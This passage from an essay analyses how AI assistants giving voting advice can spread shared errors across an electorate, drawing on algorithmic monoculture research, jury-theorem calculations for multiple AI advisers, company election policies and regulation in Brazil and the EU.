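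Anthropic's constitution for Claude, dated 21 January 2026, has the most direct statement about an AI's influence on many people at once. Askell and colleagues write that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its views could have "an outsized effect on society". They want it to help people reason well and to avoid "homogenization of views". Elsewhere, they warn that errors can be "duplicated across conversations". This is close to the worry about correlated votes, but the passage is about when Claude should act on its own initiative, not what it should tell voters.

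Anthropic considers reliance on AI healthy when people's trust depends on how reliable the source is, and compares it to trusting a good doctor or an encyclopedia. This resembles Estlund's idea of following a leader less when the leader is wrong. On politics, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed, to give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and generally not to offer "unsolicited political opinions". Our voter has asked for one, so the last rule doesn't settle what Claude should tell her.

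In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95 and 96 percent on its test of even-handedness. A model does badly on this test if, say, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. Such a test can detect unequal treatment, but not an error that affects both sides equally. For example, a model could argue carefully both for and against a water bond but give the wrong cost in both arguments.

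OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals against a model when they measure political bias. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, doubts that a refusal is a sign of bias. Refusing is plainly biased if the assistant will discuss only one party's candidates. But an assistant that declines to recommend anyone in any race treats all candidates alike, and a score that penalises this could push developers to have their assistants give more voting advice.

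Google's limits are less clear. In June 2026, Bernard found that Google's ordinary search left out AI-written answers on elections, while Gemini and AI Mode gave them. On 10 September, Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections and candidates worldwide to keep its assistants from spreading outdated or false information. The same day, Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) listed Gemini among the chatbots that were becoming more open to questions about the US midterms. Google may have applied its limits differently by country or type of question. Its stated reason does concern shared errors, and Nix supports that reason with a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

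One company's caution may also have little effect if users can switch to a less cautious assistant. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, which makes Grok, and cites a report that Grok readily endorses candidates. According to Erikson, even Claude and ChatGPT will suggest a party or candidate, though they often tell users that they can't give voting advice.

### An answer to the photographed ballot

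The best reply to our voter would combine several of the policies, because the contests on her ballot differ. She has already chosen a candidate for governor, so the assistant can skip that race unless she asks about it. For the water bond, it should give her the main facts, including who pays and who gets the water, and then the best case for each side.

If a voter asks about a school board race, the assistant can ask what matters most to her and compare the candidates on that. If she says "just tell me", it can name the candidate who comes closest to what she has described, along with the evidence that would most easily change the answer. This is a recommendation, but it is based on her aims, so the assistant will name different candidates for voters with different aims.

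If a voter asks about a county judge race, the assistant should show both candidates' records under the same headings and tell her plainly if it has found almost nothing about the challenger. If she has no view about what makes a good judge and no time to form one, the assistant should not choose for her. It can tell her that she may leave the contest blank and that the rest of her ballot will still count.

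She may find this unsatisfying, and in some elections it will be the wrong policy. If most uninformed voters would otherwise pick the first name on the ballot, a blunt recommendation from a fairly accurate assistant would help elect better judges. But the company would need good evidence that its assistant was more reliable than the voters' own choices, and nobody has such evidence for county judges. Even with that evidence, the company would in effect be choosing the county's judges, and people who care about an equal say would object however well it chose.

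## How to keep advisers' errors from being shared

An AI company can decide how its assistant answers a voter, but not how many other voters ask the same assistant. A voter who judges ballot questions correctly 55 percent of the time does much better by copying an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, and her one vote barely changes how much the electorate depends on it. But if everyone copies the assistant, the majority is right only 90 percent of the time, whereas the majority of a large electorate would almost always have been right if voters had judged independently.

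### The same conflict in hiring

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unusual happens.

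In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can have its own staff rank the applicants or use an algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms' staff make independent mistakes, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant on its list who is still available.

Suppose Ana is the best applicant, Ben is second and Carla is third, but the algorithm ranks them Ana, Carla, Ben. If both firms use it, they hire Ana and Carla. If one firm instead relies on its staff, who rank Ben first, the firms hire Ana and Ben.

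Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem has two conditions:

- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second choice.
- A firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however good the firms' staff are, an algorithm can be better than them by just enough that each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, even though both would have hired better people on average if neither had used it. A firm that uses the algorithm gains accuracy, but if both use it, the firm that hires second gets only the algorithm's second choice, when its own staff could have made an independent first choice. At a certain level of accuracy, this gain and loss balance. But a more accurate ranking also makes the firm that hires first likelier to take the best applicant, and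 that firm has no reason to consider the other's loss.

The harm in the model is usually small. In one example with three applicants, the firms' hires are worth about 4 percent less than if both firms had relied on their staff. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm.

Voting involves the same conflict between individual and collective good, but for a different reason. The firms lose because they can't both hire Ana. Any number of voters can choose the same candidate, but they lose because the majority stops correcting individual mistakes. That loss can be larger than the one in hiring, as the fall from almost 100 percent to 90 shows, but only if the electorate would have done well without the assistant.

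Raghavan has since become less worried about hiring. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a firm can profit by finding good applicants whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a result that when firms can choose their sources this way, their hires are worth at least half as much as the best possible ones, and usually much more than half. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models.

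Voters have much less reason to look for what an assistant has missed. A voter who spends a weekend finding an assistant's error about a county judge will still get the same judge as everybody else unless she can persuade many other voters. Rival campaigns and local reporters do have a motive to find such errors, but they need to know what the assistant is telling people.

Hedden and Raghavan also show that a single shared adviser need not be worse than many separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms did worst when they shared one error-prone estimate of each applicant, better when each used its own independent estimate, and best when they shared the average of those independent estimates. The harm therefore comes from losing independent information rather than from sharing an adviser. An assistant that pooled what thousands of residents separately knew about a flood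 wall could advise them all very well. But someone would have to collect that knowledge, which Hedden and Raghavan think may be impractical even for hiring, and the company that did so would have enormous influence over the vote.

### Asking several assistants

A voter can protect herself against one assistant's mistakes by consulting others. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, examine what she would then see. They imagine K advisers who answer a question with two possible answers, each independently right with probability q. When 20 advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time. Yet 61 percent of the time, the user sees at least two advisers on each side, which Sasahara and colleagues count as a split. The probability of a split is

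1 − (1 − q)^(K − 1) × (Kq + 1 − q) − q^(K − 1) × (K(1 − q) + q).

This much disagreement is normal, because on average two of the 20 advisers will be wrong. A user who doesn't know that may conclude the advice is worthless.

Most voters would ask two or three assistants, not 20. If three independent assistants are each right 90 percent of the time, they will disagree on 27 percent of questions, or about eight contests on a ballot of thirty. How far to trust the majority depends only on its lead. If it is ahead by d advisers, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, it is right with probability

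1/(1 + ((1 − q)/q)^d).

When the assistants split two to one, the majority is right 90 percent of the time, the same as a single assistant. When all three agree, they are right 99.9 percent of the time. An 11–9 vote among 20 advisers gives only as much evidence as two advisers who agree.

As the number of advisers, K, grows, both a correct majority and a visible split become almost certain, and Sasahara and colleagues compare how fast this happens. If each adviser is right with probability q, the chance of seeing no split shrinks roughly like q^K, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (4q(1 − q))^(K/2). The two rates are equal when q² = 4q(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8. If advisers are right at least 80 percent of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. If they are less accurate, a split eventually becomes at least as likely as a correct majority, first at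 14 advisers when q = 0.7 and at six when q = 0.6.

The 80 percent boundary is mainly useful to designers of services that consult many models at once. Below it, they can expect large panels to look divided more often than the majority is right, so they need to explain to users that disagreement is normal. Sasahara and colleagues have not yet tested how people react to such explanations. The boundary doesn't tell a voter when to stop adding advisers, because more advisers make the majority more reliable both above and below it.

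All these figures assume independent errors. When errors are correlated, advisers tend to agree more often, but their agreement means less. Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time and subject to a shared influence of varying strength. (The strength is a correlation between hidden scores that determine whether each adviser is right, so it is not the same as ρ.)

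| Strength of shared influence | How often the advisers split | How often all 14 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | Once in 20 million questions |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | Once in about 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63% | Once in about 66 |

Suppose a voter consults three assistants that are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 times. If half of each assistant's errors come from a source that misleads all three, they agree more often, on 86 percent of questions instead of 73, but a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 17 times. The voter can't tell from a unanimous answer whether the assistants share a source of error, because they can agree either way.

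Researchers may be able to detect shared errors by checking whether a panel of advisers splits less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would. Sasahara and colleagues warn that easy questions also reduce disagreement, so the comparison has to account for difficulty. They also give an example in which advisers with correlated errors split more often than independent ones, so an ordinary rate of disagreement doesn't prove independence.

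Asking one assistant the same question ten times is a weaker check than asking ten assistants. Repetition can show that an answer varies at random, as answers did in the Hungarian test. But if the model is usually wrong about a race, asking it more often makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong. Voters can't detect this from how the answers split, because a model that is right 30 percent of the time gives split answers as often as one that is right 70 percent of the time.

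Consulting several assistants can also bring back the conflict between individual and collective good. In the earlier example with p = 0.55, three independent assistants each advised an equal share of the 20 percent of a large electorate who followed AI advice, and the electorate chose the worse option on only 1 question in 1,000. If every follower instead asks all three and does what most of them recommend, the advice she follows is right 97.2 percent of the time instead of 90. But all the followers are then wrong together whenever at least two assistants are wrong, so the electorate chooses the worse option on 28 questions in 1,000.

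Followers can avoid this by taking the assistants' advice only when all three agree and otherwise using their own judgement. The electorate is then again wrong on one question in 1,000. But if these voters are also right 55 percent of the time on their own, each is right only about 88 percent of the time, slightly less often than if she had copied one assistant. She can do better by spending more time on the contests where the assistants disagree. Eight such contests on her ballot could take most of an evening.

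Sasahara and colleagues limit their framework to questions with a correct answer, so it would cover when voter registration closes but not whether a tax is fair. If three assistants give different answers about the tax, the differences may reflect a real dispute, and combining the answers into one verdict would hide that dispute from millions of people.

### Advisers that argue against each other

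In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) proposes that language models replace human experts as advisers to democratic assemblies. Several hundred elected representatives would consult the models, debate the issue and then vote. He thinks the models could make representatives more independent of one another, since each could ask her own questions instead of sitting through the same hearing. He expects debate to catch many of the models' mistakes, and the remaining ones to be mostly random and cancel out in the vote.

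That expectation is doubtful if the representatives all use the same model, or several models with similar errors. Špecián's further safeguards partly address this. An assembly could put its questions to several models trained on different data and look for inconsistencies. The models could debate each other, or write dissenting opinions that point out weaknesses in the main advice. An automated service could send each question to all the models and summarise the majority view and the dissent. Špecián also suggests training representatives to question models well, and building models for the task under publicly approved rules.

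He sets general elections aside, and some of his safeguards would be hard to extend to them. Representatives have to defend their positions to colleagues who may have received different advice. A voter who shows her assistant a photo of her ballot usually does so alone, and nobody asks her to justify her choice of judge. She also has to decide thirty contests in an evening, while an assembly might spend weeks on one bill.

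Dissenting opinions would be easier to extend, because an assistant can write one in seconds. But if the assistant never found the running costs of a water plant, it will omit them from both its main answer and its dissent. Another company's model might find them, which is why Špecián expects dissent from different models to work better than one model's criticism of itself. Even then, both models may draw on the same incomplete county report and miss the same costs.

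A public version of his proposal might suit a mass electorate better than millions of private versions. A few weeks before the election, a library or local newspaper could have several models argue for and against each ballot measure and publish the arguments. The campaigns, the water agency and anyone who had worked at the plant could then correct any errors. This would create another shared source, but people could find its errors before they voted. It would take money and editors' time, so it is more realistic for a few ballot measures than for every seat on a school board.

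### Giving different voters different answers

A company could keep its assistant's mistakes from reaching every follower by varying the advice on purpose. Suppose again that 20 percent of a large electorate follows an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, and the other voters are right 55 percent of the time. The company could have the assistant give 35 percent of its followers the opposite of the recommendation it would otherwise make. When that recommendation is wrong, the better option gets 51 percent of the vote, and when it is right, the better option gets 57 percent. The majority is almost always right in both cases.

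But more than a third of the followers would get advice that contradicted the assistant's own assessment, and the advice would be right only 62 percent of the time on average. A doctor who gave a third of her patients the worse drug, so that an error in her textbook couldn't harm all of them, would betray those patients even if the policy saved lives. The company could tell users what it was doing, but most would then presumably stop following the recommendations, which would itself protect the majority without any randomness.

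Deliberately varied advice can also do harm when voters most need help. Suppose that, because of a false rumour, only 45 percent of the voters who don't follow the advice choose correctly. If all the followers get the correct recommendation, the better option wins with 56 percent of the vote. If 35 percent of the followers get the opposite recommendation, the better option loses with 49 percent.

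Randomness is easier to defend in hiring. Hedden and Raghavan discuss a proposal by the philosopher Kathleen Creel that firms randomise some decisions, so that one algorithm doesn't shut the same applicants out everywhere. An applicant may have some claim to a chance at a job, but a candidate for county judge has no similar claim to the votes of people who, by their own standards, should prefer her opponent.

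Choosing at random doesn't make the advice worse when the options are equally good by the voter's own standards. In the Japanese test, three left-wing parties matched some of the invented voters equally well, but the models nearly always chose the Communists. An assistant could list all three, or pick one at random if the user insisted on a single name. Either way, it would no longer send all the tied votes to the same party.

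Companies could also vary which of several equally reliable sources an assistant reads, so that one newspaper's mistake would reach only some users. But two neighbours might then see different accounts of the same judge. The sources would have to be chosen at random, regardless of the neighbours' politics, and outside researchers would find this hard to check. Everyone should get polling places and deadlines from the official source.

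### What regulators ask of AI companies

Some authorities want AI assistants to give no voting advice. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has called on companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for it, because nobody can verify how the chatbots arrive at their recommendations.

Brazil has gone further. On 2 March, its electoral court approved rules on AI for the October 2026 elections (Richter 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). Tech Policy Press' *Brazil is preparing for its first real AI election* explains that companies offering AI tools may not let them rank or recommend candidates or express an electoral preference. The ban applies even when a user asks for a recommendation.

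A ban reduces the reliance rate π directly, and anyone can test whether a company is complying by asking its chatbot whom to vote for. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that journalists from the news agency AFP did this some weeks after the rules took effect and found that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all still ranked candidates. One of ChatGPT's two "technically" best options, the governor of São Paulo, had already ruled out running. The rules set no specific penalties, although a lawyer told AFP that the court could impose daily fines. Erikson objects that a blanket ban also takes help away from people who find party platforms hard to use.

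The alternative is to allow voting advice that meets certain standards. Simon, writing for Liberties, says companies should not offer personalised voting advice unless it is accurate, transparent, consistent and accountable, and that assistants should otherwise direct users to official election sites or established voting tools. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants any AI system that gives voting advice to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including accuracy and consistency.

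Making AI advisers more consistent without making them more accurate could make shared errors worse, because identical mistakes don't cancel out the way random ones mostly do. However, testers can find a consistent error with a single question, and the company can correct it for all users at once. Regulators who require consistency should therefore also require tests on the actual races on the ballot, early enough for companies to fix any errors.

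Simon explains that under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks must already assess and reduce foreseeable harms, including harms to democratic processes. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections. She sees a gap between the two laws because chatbots search the web like search engines but also write personalised answers.

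On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot in that category. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI must assess risks to elections every year, submit to independent audits and share data with regulators and approved researchers. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The Commission can fine it up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

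None of these duties is specifically about correlated errors. A company could report its assistant's average accuracy and partisan lean without saying whether the assistant repeats the same mistakes across users, or whether rival assistants make them too. Auditors could check by asking several assistants each question many times. The data that companies share with researchers could also help estimate π if they include how often people ask for voting advice and what they are told.

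Erikson supports independent audits too, and suggests that governments or companies could pay universities and civil society organisations to do them. She expects few voters to read the results, but thinks news coverage would push companies to improve. Audits work more slowly than a ban, so more bad advice circulates in the meantime, but they preserve the advice that helps people.

### Purpose-built voting tools

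Questionnaires such as StemWijzer and Kieskompas already meet several of these demands. They publish their methods and give the same result to anyone who enters the same answers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that they show users where the parties stand and which ones fit their preferences best, rather than give voting advice. But a voter can copy the top party on the list as easily as a chatbot's recommendation.

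But these tools are shared sources too, and Wahl-O-Mat has a very large following. If its makers choose statements that favour one party, they favour it for every user. Judged only by how widely errors are shared, a popular questionnaire could be more dangerous than a chatbot that few people follow.

Errors in a voting advice tool such as Wahl-O-Mat are easier to contain. A party can complain during the campaign if the tool misstates its position. Many such errors also affect only some users. If Wahl-O-Mat records the wrong answer for the Greens on one statement, the top result changes only for people whose best matches were already close. Where two tools use different methods, as in the Netherlands, a voter can also compare them and see why they disagree, which she can't do with two chatbots that don't explain how they weigh her views. But a biased choice of statements is harder to notice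 than a wrong answer, and competing tools might share the bias.

A bigger weakness is that such tools mostly cover parties in large elections, and someone has to collect and check every party's positions. Few places have anything similar for county judge or school board races, which wrong advice can most easily change. A county library could send all the candidates the same ten questions and publish their answers unedited. AI assistants could quote those answers to anyone who asked. Most voters who asked an assistant would then rely on the same page, but each candidate could check that her answers on it were correct.
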